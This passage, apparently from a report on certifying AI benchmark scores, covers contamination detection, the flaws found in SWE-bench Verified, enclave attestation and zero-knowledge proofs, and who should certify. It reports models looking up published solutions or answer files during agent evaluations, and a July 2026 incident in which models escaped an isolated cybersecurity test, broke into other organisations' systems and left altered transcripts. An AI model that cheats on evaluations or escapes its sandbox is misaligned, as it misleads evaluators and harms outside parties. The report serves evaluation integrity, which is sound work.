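- **LLM Dataset Inference** got 28 of 32 verdicts right when the unseen set closely matched the suspect one. But it wrongly concluded that all three sizes of the model OLMo 2 had trained on parts of MMLU and DROP, probably because the comparison items differed in difficulty or style.
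- **Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** has another model write the comparison set. With 2,000 texts to learn from, that model wrote unconvincing imitations, and only 12 of 32 verdicts were right. With far more text, 23 were.
- **CoDeC** checks whether showing the model other items from the same set makes it less confident. It gave nearly identical scores to parts of a collection that a model had trained on and parts it hadn't.

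If the benefits assistant's suspect test items come from last autumn and the unseen ones from this spring, the method may detect differences between the two periods rather than whether the assistant was trained on the suspect items. A certifier could avoid this by writing 4,000 items at once and keeping a random half secret, but few benchmarks have such a reserve.

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, describe a method that needs only the model's text output. They have the model predict the next word at selected points in a document, with and without three related documents in the prompt. The related documents usually improve predictions on text the model hasn't seen, but can disrupt its recall of text it was trained on. On open models, the method caught 89% of the datasets used in training and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. If one test in five has leaked, a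 test flagged by a detector with these error rates has an 82% chance of having leaked (0.2 × 0.89 correct flags against 0.8 × 0.05 false ones), and an unflagged test has a chance of about 3%.

Those rates don't carry over to commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, which made the results unreliable, and the Kimi and DeepSeek models gave no clear signal. The method also requires the tester to write the start of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow. Lau and colleagues add that capable models already predict common text well, so the method has less and less to detect.

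These tests can't decide a certificate on their own, whether they flag contamination or find none. A clean result also goes out of date quickly. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that detection methods can find only past contamination, so the next checkpoint needs a new check.

### Fresh items and cutoff dates

A simpler approach is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls. In 2024, Scale AI did this with GSM1k, a new set of problems written to match GSM8K in difficulty. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models did about as well as on GSM8K. This check needs only ordinary access to the model.

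Suppose the certifier writes 500 fresh benefits questions, and the assistant scores 85% on them and 91% on the old 2,000. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 500 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 2,000) = 1.7 points,

so the 95% interval for the drop is about 2.6 to 9.4 points, which is clearly more than chance. A leak of 10% would add only 1.5 points, and 500 questions couldn't reliably detect that.

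A drop can also mean that the new questions are harder. The certifier can check this by giving both sets to a model trained before the old test existed. If that model's score also drops by 6 points, the new questions are harder and there is no sign of a leak. Changing the names and numbers in old items takes less work than writing new ones, but it mainly tests whether the model memorised the wording. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the kinds of change before scoring, so that nobody can pick the ones that give a convenient result.

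If there are enough fresh items, the certifier can use the assistant's score on them in place of its old score, without needing to know whether the old test leaked. The assistant fails because it scored 85% on the fresh items, regardless of why it scored 91% on the old test.

Evaluators who can't write new questions sometimes compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. The check requires dated questions and a reliable cutoff, but developers report their own cutoffs and outsiders usually can't verify them. It has no fixed error rate, because the result depends on how much the questions have changed. A benefits assistant may do worse on recent questions because the law has changed, even if no test questions leaked. *AusClinBench* shows how large this effect could be, since 684 of 791 failures on its policy questions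 disappeared when the model could read the relevant rule. The certifier should therefore supply the rule with both old and new questions before treating a drop as evidence of contamination.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that ask a model to fix real bugs in public software. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after engineers had checked the tasks, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

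At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the automatic tests required particular details, such as a function name that the task never mentioned, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task hadn't requested. The remaining 5.1% had other problems. These were the tasks most likely to be flawed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is lower. But the 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, and if all of them were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could not score above about 84%.

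GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that wasn't in the task description. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software, which it could have learned from the public release notes.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, to draw out anything they had memorized. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's ID. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and reviewed the strongest cases by hand.

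OpenAI's findings are strong evidence that all three models had trained on some of the tasks. They don't show how many points this added to the models' scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate. OpenAI sells one of the three models, but it reported contamination in all of them. Epoch AI also marks the benchmark as "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same method found fewer and milder cases and no model reproduced a complete fix.

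The 31 tasks also suggest an easy way to check other tests. A certifier could add a few unscored items with deliberately wrong answers in the key, such as an income limit of $1,437 that appears in no official rule. A model that gives this answer has almost certainly seen the key.

### Models that find the answers during the test

Keeping a test out of the training data doesn't help if the model can look up the answers. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched past test logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, models had solved tasks by finding published solutions online (three cases for GPT-5 and one for o3). On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the software that already contained the bug fix. These cases made up only 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench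 Verified logs, but the figures are lower bounds because the search tool could miss some. Models also found an answer offline, in a configuration file where CAISI had accidentally left it.

The problem is much larger for agents built to search the web. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that many exam websites have copied, the agent found a page with both the question and its answer. Gemini Deep Research visited such pages for 60 of 100 questions from another set.

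Wang and colleagues estimate that these finds raised scores by up to 4%. The gain is small because the agent would have got most of the questions right anyway. On MedMCQA it scored 97.5% where it found the answer, and 84.4% where its searches turned up benchmark-related sites but not the question or the answer. The difference is 13.1 points, so finding answers to 24% of the questions would add about 0.24 × 13.1 = 3.1 points. Web access as a whole raised the score from 72.5% to 87.3%, so most of the benefit seems to come from legitimate research.

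That estimate assumes the compared questions are equally hard, which is doubtful. The agent scored only 61.7% on questions it found without their answers, perhaps because it searches longest when a question is hard. If so, the leaked answers may have helped more than estimated.

Cutting off internet access is the usual remedy, but it isn't always enough. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models escaped an isolated cybersecurity test and broke into other organisations' systems. The developer had deliberately relaxed the safety settings, and accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key. An independent investigation found that the transcripts had been altered, so a log stored inside the test system can't prove that the isolation held.

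A benefits assistant is unlikely to break out of its test environment, but it does have a search tool, and disabling that tool would mean testing a different product. The certifier should restrict searches to the official documents the assistant will use after release, and save every page the assistant retrieves on a separate machine. Software can then look for long passages shared with the test questions, as Wang and colleagues did, and a language model can check whether the pages contain the answers. In their trials, 95% to 100% of the pages the model flagged did contain the answers, but it missed about a sixth of the cases on the one set where they measured misses.

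### Keeping a test clean

Private test sets are the best starting point for a certificate, because direct contamination is the easiest kind to prevent and probably the most damaging. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) keeps the items of its language benchmark private, publishes scores on an open leaderboard and releases only examples that aren't used for scoring. But a private set becomes less reliable with use, because every run exposes the items to whoever operates the servers, and every list of failed items helps the maker tune its product to the test. The certifier of the benefits assistant should run the test on hardware it controls if it can, and tell the maker only the scores for each language and topic.

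Refreshing the items limits the damage from any leak. If the certifier replaces the oldest 500 of the 2,000 questions at every test, no question is used more than four times. Each round also provides the comparison between fresh and old items at no extra cost. But scores from different rounds aren't strictly comparable, because the new questions may be easier or harder. This matters more for a leaderboard than for a certificate with a fixed threshold, though the threshold still means less if the difficulty drifts. Experts must also be paid to write new questions for as long as the certificate is in use.

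Programs such as Lumos can generate new questions far more cheaply. Angulo and colleagues favour publishing the generator so that others can produce new questions too. Publishing it is risky for certification, because an assistant's maker could train it on a million questions from the same templates. A certifier that uses generated questions should therefore keep some of the templates private.

Exclusion agreements are promises by developers not to train on a test. Benchmark makers can support them with a password on the files, as OpenAI recommends, or with a canary string, a unique random marker that lets developers filter out any page containing it. A model that can complete the marker has probably trained on the file. But someone who copies a question onto a forum will probably leave the marker out, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer has kept its promise. An agreement takes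 little effort and is worth having, especially if it bars a hosting company from storing the questions, but a certifier shouldn't rely on it alone.

For the benefits assistant, the best combination is a private set with regular replacements and a contract against storing the items. The generated questions can supplement this.

### Errors in a test that outsiders can't see

A serious objection to private tests is that outsiders can't find their mistakes. MedCalc-Bench asks models to calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes, and its makers used GPT-4 to help produce the answer key. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) could check that key only because the benchmark was public. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, they had AI models recalculate the answers several times, then asked doctors to work through 50 of the cases with the largest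 disagreements. The doctors agreed with the recalculated answers in 74% of these cases and with the original key in 20%. Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the 1,047 test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate, and that the key made leading models look 16 to 23 points less accurate than they were.

Much smaller errors would matter for a certificate. If 3% of the answers in the benefits test are wrong, an assistant with a true accuracy of 92% will score about 0.97 × 92 = 89%, and fail. Private tests do contain such errors. One doctor wrote all the answers for *AusClinBench*, and nobody has independently reviewed them. In October 2026 he corrected one that was based on an outdated guideline.

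The objection is a good reason to distrust a private test that only its author has read, but a confidential test can still have reviewers. Two benefits experts who work for neither the maker nor the certifier could answer every question without seeing the answer key, and a third could settle disagreements. If the assistant fails narrowly, another panel could recheck the answers marked wrong, along with a random sample of those marked right so that the corrections don't all favour the maker.

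The certifier can also publish the questions once it stops using them. Outsiders would find mistakes too late to change the result of that test, but in time to correct the next one and to judge how far to trust the certifier. To let anyone confirm that the released questions are the ones it used, the certifier can publish a cryptographic hash of the test set on the day of the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one answer would produce a different code.

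## Showing that the score belongs to the released model

A clean test still describes only the system that the certifier tested, and the public may get a different one. The claim for the benefits assistant names a model file saved on 4 January and version 14 of the standing instructions. Someone who asks the assistant a question in March sees only the reply and can't tell which file or instructions produced it. A technician might have installed the wrong file, or the maker might have switched to a smaller model to save money. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) compares a deliberate switch to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A vendor could train a model to be safe and unbiased, which lowers its performance somewhat, publish the safety results, and then sell the model without that training.

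### A leaderboard entry and an election test

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download. In the announcement, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Meta advertised a score of 1,417 on Chatbot Arena, but the score belonged to "an experimental chat version". LMArena, which runs the site, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score. In these, the experimental version wrote longer replies with more formatting and emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

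Meta broke no explicit rule. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that the site allowed customised versions and that Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental". But readers couldn't tell from the label that the result didn't apply to the free model.

A dispute in 2026 is harder to judge. Before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI products voters' questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline or skip a required step. Answers from Anthropic's Claude were wrong or outdated one time in three, and those from ChatGPT one time in ten.

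Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, the interface for software developers, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) includes both statements in its summary of McQue's NPR story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

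The objection is plausible because such differences have occurred before. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Anthropic told reporters in 2024 that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and perhaps the API later. The reporters then retried a few questions on other companies' consumer products. Meta AI and Google's Gemini gave stock answers that were not very informative but not wrong, unlike the answers from their APIs.

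The nonprofit's comparison could show whether voters on the website got equally bad answers, but only if it gives figures to support the word "comparable." If Claude is wrong a third of the time, it takes about 1,900 answers from each interface to show that the error rates are within 5 points of each other, by the same calculation as for the gap between English and Spanish.

Meta had entered a different model from the one it released. With Claude, the model may have been the same while the instructions and filters around it differed. Checking only the model file would detect a switch like Meta's but not a difference like the one Anthropic described.

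### Publishing a hash and rerunning the test

The easiest evidence to produce is a set of hashes, like the one the certifier publishes for its test set. The maker of the benefits assistant would calculate a hash each for the model file, the standing instructions, the filter and the serving software, and the certifier would print these on the certificate along with the settings. Anyone with access to the servers could later recalculate the hashes and compare them with those on the certificate.

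Publishing a hash works well for a model that people can download. If Meta had published the hash of its leaderboard entry, any user could have seen that the downloaded file was different. But only the maker and its hosting company hold the files of the benefits assistant, so the public would have to trust them or an auditor who has had inside access. Hashes also can't distinguish important changes from trivial ones, since correcting a typo in the instructions changes the hash as completely as rewriting them. The official documents behind the search tool have to change whenever the rules do, so the certificate should name their source instead of giving a hash.

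An outsider can also rerun the test on the released product, as LMArena did with Maverick. The certifier would open ordinary accounts and ask its questions through the phone app, so that the test covers the instructions, the search tool and the filter as well as the model. Suppose the assistant scored 92% on the original 2,000 items. If the released version gets only 85% right, the certifier would detect the drop about nine times in ten with 300 new questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 90%, it would need about 6,300. The questions pass through the maker's servers, so the certifier can't treat them as private afterwards.

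A matching score doesn't prove that the model is the same. For a claim about accuracy this hardly matters, because the public still gets the certified accuracy. It matters more for rare errors, such as wrong appeal deadlines, which 300 general questions would probably miss. A dishonest maker could also recognise the certifier's accounts and give them the better version, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. A rerun covers only the day it is run, so catching later unannounced changes takes repeated checks.

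### Running the test inside secure hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a stronger method for cases where the developer won't hand over its model and the auditor won't hand over its questions. The test runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a sealed-off part of a computer. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the company operating the machine can't read or alter what happens inside. The hardware also signs statements, called attestations, about which program ran on which model and data.

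For the benefits assistant, the procedure would go as follows:

1. The certifier settles the test program and the questions, with a regulator's agreement if there is one.
2. The enclave starts from a published program and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs the key together with a hash of the program. The maker and the certifier check the signature and make sure that the hash matches the program they expect.
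3. The maker encrypts the model for the enclave and loads it. The certifier does the same with the test program and the questions. Neither can read the other's files.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score. The hardware signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
5. After release, the assistant runs in a new enclave. This enclave calculates the hash of the model that the maker loads and shuts down if it doesn't match the log.
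6. A user sends an encrypted question and receives the reply with a signed statement that links the model, the question, the reply and the score. If the reply is wrong, the user can show a regulator which model gave it.

The first four steps prove only that some model earned the score. The last two link that model to the released product, so a maker that tests in an enclave and then serves the public from ordinary machines has proved little about the model people use.

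Schnabl and colleagues write that the signature in step 4 covers the score, but their listing of the protocol omits the score from the signed data, which contains only the two hashes. Anyone who builds the system should add it, because otherwise somebody could put a forged score next to a genuine signature.

They tested a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, XSum (a summarising task) and ToxicChat (real users' messages, including some jailbreaks). These enclaves have limited memory and no graphics processor, so the researchers compressed the model. The table compares the compressed model with an uncompressed copy on a graphics processor outside an enclave. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

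| Measure | Compressed model in the enclave | Uncompressed model on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times instead compares the graphics processor with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about 5 times on graphics processors that support enclaves. They had not measured this, and at the time such an enclave could not span several graphics processors, which limited model size.

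A test is affordable at the prototype's speed. If the benefits assistant writes 2,000 replies of 500 tokens each, the computing costs about $58 instead of $1.20 and takes a little over six days. The prototype is too slow for serving the public, because a single reply would take four and a half minutes.

Commercial services may already be more practical. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model inside an enclave and publishes a list of the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt (the standing instructions). An attestation that covers the system prompt would have answered part of the question about Claude's safeguards.

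### Gaps in the attestation

Because the prototype uses compression, its score may not reflect the released model's performance, which is the problem the method is meant to solve. The design allows a developer to test a compressed model and serve the full one, with a signed statement proving that the compressed model was made from the full one. The statement doesn't prove that the two perform alike, and in the prototype their MMLU scores were 7.5 points apart, partly because they differed in how much text they could process at once. A certifier should accept a score only if it came from the exact version that the public will use.

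Grading written answers is also difficult. The enclave releases only one overall score, which works for multiple-choice questions, but experts can't grade written advice they can't see. The certifier could estimate an AI grader's error rates elsewhere, then load it into the enclave. Or the enclave could sign each reply and release it for experts to grade outside. Bicakci's design takes the second approach. It is meant for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications, and it produces a signed record of each application, the model and scoring guide, and the resulting evaluation.

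The signature also covers only what runs inside the enclave. If the benefits assistant's search tool or safety filter runs on another machine, the maker can change it without affecting the attestation.

Everyone has to trust the company that makes the secure hardware. In the prototype that company is Amazon, which also runs the cloud service, so the model's maker and the certifier still depend on the host. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, for example by observing patterns in the encrypted memory. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several vendors, so people can choose which vendor's signature to trust. That makes a forged score harder to pass off, but it also gives an attacker more places to steal the model or the questions, since breaking into one enclave is enough.

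### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a hardware company. It proves mathematically that a calculation is correct, and can keep some of the numbers secret. South and colleagues use a type called a zkSNARK, a short proof that anyone can check without further help from the developer.

Each proof shows that a model whose parameters have a particular hash gives a particular reply to one test question. The question, reply and hash are public. The parameters stay secret, although the proof reveals the general type of model. Software first translates the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions, then creates a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them. The developer runs the test as usual and makes a proof for each reply. Anyone can then compare the proven replies with the answer key and work out the score. A developer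 that wants to keep the replies secret can add another proof that reveals only the score, which takes more computation.

After release, a user can challenge any reply, and the developer has to prove that the certified model produces it. The proof can come later, so it doesn't delay the reply. Suppose the developer of the benefits assistant secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of questions, and that the certified model would not have given those replies. The chance that 100 random challenges include at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Because the assistant runs at a temperature of 0.3, the developer would also have to record the random choices behind each reply to be able to reproduce those that did come from the certified model.

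The main obstacle is the time it takes to make the proofs. South and colleagues measured it for eight models, including these five:

| Model | Parameters | Time to make one proof | Time to check it | Size of the key for making proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 0.7 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older design for text) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
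| Image generator (second half only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT (a tiny language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

The time depends on the number of calculations, not directly on the number of parameters, so nanoGPT took about 20 times as long as the larger image generator. It took 2,781 seconds, or 46 minutes, for a single token. At that rate, a 500-token reply would take 16 days and 2,000 such replies would take 88 years, though many machines could share the work. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model in the enclave prototype, has 32,000 times as many parameters as nanoGPT.

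Those figures come from a general-purpose tool in 2024. South and colleagues mention other researchers who had already produced proofs for particular larger language models, using software written for graphics processors. But Bicakci wrote in April 2026 that proofs remained prohibitively expensive for models with tens of billions of parameters. He gives no measurements and is arguing for secure hardware, so a certifier should ask for a current proving time before ruling the method out. The method is already practical for small models. For example, a bank that scores loan applications with a simple regression could prove each decision in a fraction of a second.

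The method suits public tests better than private ones because the developer makes the proofs and so has to see the questions. An enclave can hide the questions from the developer. The proofs also depend on a set of public numbers, and anyone who kept the secret values used to create those numbers could forge a proof. Usually, many people help create the numbers, which keeps them secure as long as at least one person destroys their part of the secret.

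### A valid signature on a bad test

Suppose the benefits assistant scores 91% only because many of the test items leaked into its training data. An enclave will still sign that score, and a zero-knowledge proof of it will still be valid, because the model did give those replies. South and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train a model to do well on a particular benchmark, serve that same model to the public and pass every check.

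The same is true of a test with a wrong answer key, or with an AI grader that overlooks mistakes in Spanish. Bicakci writes that attestation "does not prove that an evaluation is fair or scientifically correct". Secrecy can make such faults harder to find, since nobody outside sees the questions or the replies. The independent experts should therefore finish reviewing a private test before the certifier loads it into an enclave.

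For the benefits assistant, it would probably be enough to put hashes on the certificate, have an auditor recalculate them on the live servers, and rerun 300 questions through the app. These checks would catch an installation mistake and most switches to a much worse model, and the main expense would be the experts' grading time. An enclave becomes worth its cost if the company that owns the underlying model refuses to give an auditor access to its servers, or if cheaper models would save the maker so much money that the certifier can't rely on occasional inspections.

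## Choosing who certifies

A certifier has to be willing to fail the product. Rejecting an incomplete claim, hiring experts to check an AI grader and inspecting live servers all cost money and annoy the maker. An auditor who hopes the maker will hire them again next year has a reason to be lenient. If the benefits office has already announced the launch date, it may not want a strict certifier either.

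### Five candidates

| Certifier | Who pays | Access | Who checks it | What its finding covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Everything | Nobody, unless outsiders can repeat the test | Whatever the developer chose to test |
| A paid auditor | Usually the developer | What the contract allows | An accreditation body, if the auditor has accreditation for this kind of test | The scope in the contract |
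| A licensed independent verification organisation | The developer, directly or through a common fund | What the licensing rules require | The licensing body | One system in one stated use |
| A benchmark consortium | Its members and entrants | Submitted results, code and logs | Rival members | A score on the consortium's own test |
| A government laboratory | Taxpayers | What developers submit | Government auditors, and readers of its published methods | Performance on the laboratory's data, often without a pass mark |

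Choosing a certifier involves a tradeoff between access and independence. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, note that internal auditors may have conflicts of interest, while outside auditors may lack critical data. They suggest that outsiders examine a system's results and also interview the people who build, run and use it. They tried this on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing assistance tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts about the method. This is early evidence that the method is usable, but it doesn't show that approved systems work better. Interviews with the people who build and run the benefits assistant might reveal that nobody is responsible for updating the search tool when the law changes, which a test score from January can't show.

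Independent verification organisations, or IVOs, are the newest candidate. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe them as licensed, expert-led bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in demand for such work. They propose that an IVO record its question, methods and required evidence before testing. Its finding would apply only to one version of a system in one use, not to the developer's other products. If the developer withholds information, the IVO can report that the evidence is insufficient instead of passing the system.

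A licensing body would then check the IVO's work by reviewing random cases, high-stakes cases and cases that drew complaints. Kalkar and colleagues also want to test individual evaluators with simulated cases that are indistinguishable from real ones. A licensing body could, for example, send an IVO a copy of the benefits assistant altered to give wrong appeal deadlines, and see whether the IVO fails it.

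### Database benchmarks with auditors and challenges

Benchmark certification is older than language models. In the 1980s, database companies advertised how many transactions per second their systems could process, but each could run the test in its own way. In 1988, eight companies founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) to set common rules.

In TPC-C, the council's best-known benchmark, a system processes orders for an imaginary wholesaler. The company selling the system runs the test and pays a council-certified auditor. The auditing firm must gain nothing from the result except its fee, and it must not have advised the company on performance for that benchmark. The company must publish a full disclosure report that lists the hardware, software, settings and prices in enough detail for others to repeat the test.

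Other members can then challenge the result during a 60-day review period. A technical board examines each challenge and advises the council, which can reject the result. Competitors have the expertise to find a violation and a commercial reason to look for one.

The council had to change its rules as companies found ways around them. In 1993, the Standish Group, a consultancy, accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database mainly to raise its score on an earlier benchmark, TPC-A. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules. The council later banned "benchmark specials", features that improve a test result but that ordinary customers wouldn't use. It also polices advertising. In 2009 it fined Oracle $10,000 for an advertisement that claimed a better result than IBM's before Oracle had published one. The fine was trivial for a company of Oracle's size, so the embarrassment probably mattered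 more.

### MLPerf and review by rival entrants

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium whose members include chipmakers and cloud companies, organises MLPerf, which measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Entrants run the tests on their own machines and submit results, code and logs by a common deadline. In the "closed" division, they all use the same model and must reach the same quality target, so nobody can gain speed by producing worse answers.

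The entrants then spend several weeks examining one another's submissions and raising objections. A review committee settles these before MLCommons publishes all the results on the same day. In tests that measure how a trained model runs, entrants must also pass compliance checks. One check sends the same input repeatedly. If the system becomes much faster, it may be storing answers instead of calculating them. The committee can order audits of up to two submissions per round, one of them picked at random. Those entrants must give an auditor the materials and machine access needed to verify the result.

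### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000 and has run the tests continuously since 2017. Developers anywhere can submit software for free. They send a compiled program, which NIST can run on its own computers without seeing the source code, and NIST tests it with photographs that the developers never receive. The photographs come from government sources such as visa applications and police records. NIST publishes error rates for each program and updates the results as new programs arrive.

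Developers might still learn something about the photographs from repeated scores, so NIST limits how often they can submit, typically to one program every four months. The tests are large enough to compare demographic groups in detail. NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences covered 189 programs and about 18 million photographs.

NIST doesn't issue certificates or set a pass mark. The buyer has to decide whether an error rate is acceptable, which makes sense because unlocking a phone and identifying a suspect call for different limits. The submitted program may be a prototype that the developer doesn't sell, so the buyer also needs evidence that the product uses the tested version.

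### Which features suit language models

A certifier could easily adopt the ban on benchmark specials by forbidding instructions that help only with the test, such as a line telling the benefits assistant to mention every exception whenever a question has the test's usual format. NIST's limit on submissions and MLPerf's random audits would also work.

Letting rivals challenge results is harder to copy for AI benchmarks. Experts may disagree about whether an answer left out an important exception, whereas people counting database transactions get the same number. Rivals also can't repeat a test whose questions are private. When the certifier publishes its retired questions, it could also show rivals the graded replies, and a successful challenge could still lead it to withdraw the result.

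NIST's arrangement depends on having the software on its own computers. Developers of large commercial models rarely hand them over, so a government laboratory would have to send the questions to the developer's servers unless the test runs in secure hardware. Photographs of the same person remain a match for years, but a change in benefits law can make an answer key wrong overnight, so the laboratory would have to employ benefits experts permanently.

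MLCommons has applied the consortium model to language models with the AILuminate safety benchmark, first released in December 2024. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, with about 12,000 private prompts for official tests and a separate set for practice. AI graders judge the replies, and the choice of grader had a large effect in the reanalysis of AILuminate items described earlier. The grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent", are mostly relative to reference models, so "Good" means roughly as safe as those models and doesn't correspond to a fixed failure rate. Such a grade can help a buyer choose between two models, but it can't support a claim like "at least 90% correct".

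### Services on sale in 2026

Companies already sell many kinds of AI assurance, a broad term for checking and reporting on AI systems. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the British market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Third-party firms made up only a small part of that market.

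In October 2026, the standards company BSI launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management, according to *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026). In *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, BSI describes the language model service as a test of a customer's own adapted model against "defined, measurable criteria". Such a test is closer to what the benefits office needs than a score for the underlying model.

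BSI advertises the service by citing its accreditation from three national bodies for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. A company can meet that standard while selling an inaccurate product, so the accreditation is evidence about BSI's work on management systems, not about its test of language models. A buyer should ask BSI, like any other auditor, for the test's size, scoring rule and pass mark.

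Accountants are entering the market too. The American accountants' institute (AICPA) and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, have announced a joint offering that combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assurance, calls the offering promising in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune. Quarterly tests would suit the benefits assistant better than a yearly audit, since its maker replaces the underlying model every 26 weeks.

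### American laws and the White House accord

US lawmakers have quickly taken up independent verification, but mostly for purposes other than certifying benchmark scores. The table is based on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of laws and proposals as of October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who must undergo assessment | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | Nobody; organisations can apply for state designation as IVOs | Safety and risk, mainly of models |
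| California AB 1405 | Law, September 2026 | Nobody; AI auditors must register by 2029 | Not specified |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | Volunteers, in a pilot with up to five IVOs | AI systems, against state standards |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Catastrophic risks |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law, April 2026 | Nobody; a state commission studies the idea | None |
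| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, December 2025 | Nobody; IVOs could obtain a voluntary licence | Risks the IVO chooses |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Frontier models, twice a year | Catastrophic risks |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | Catastrophic risks |

The Connecticut pilot is the closest match for the benefits assistant, because it covers systems instead of models and isn't limited to catastrophes. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives them a reason to volunteer, but it could also help a company defend itself against someone who lost money by following wrong advice. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.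 The federal discussion draft could similarly protect the checkers too much, since it would make IVOs immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* by Mascellino (2026) describes its commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding. Basu (2026) was critical and summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.
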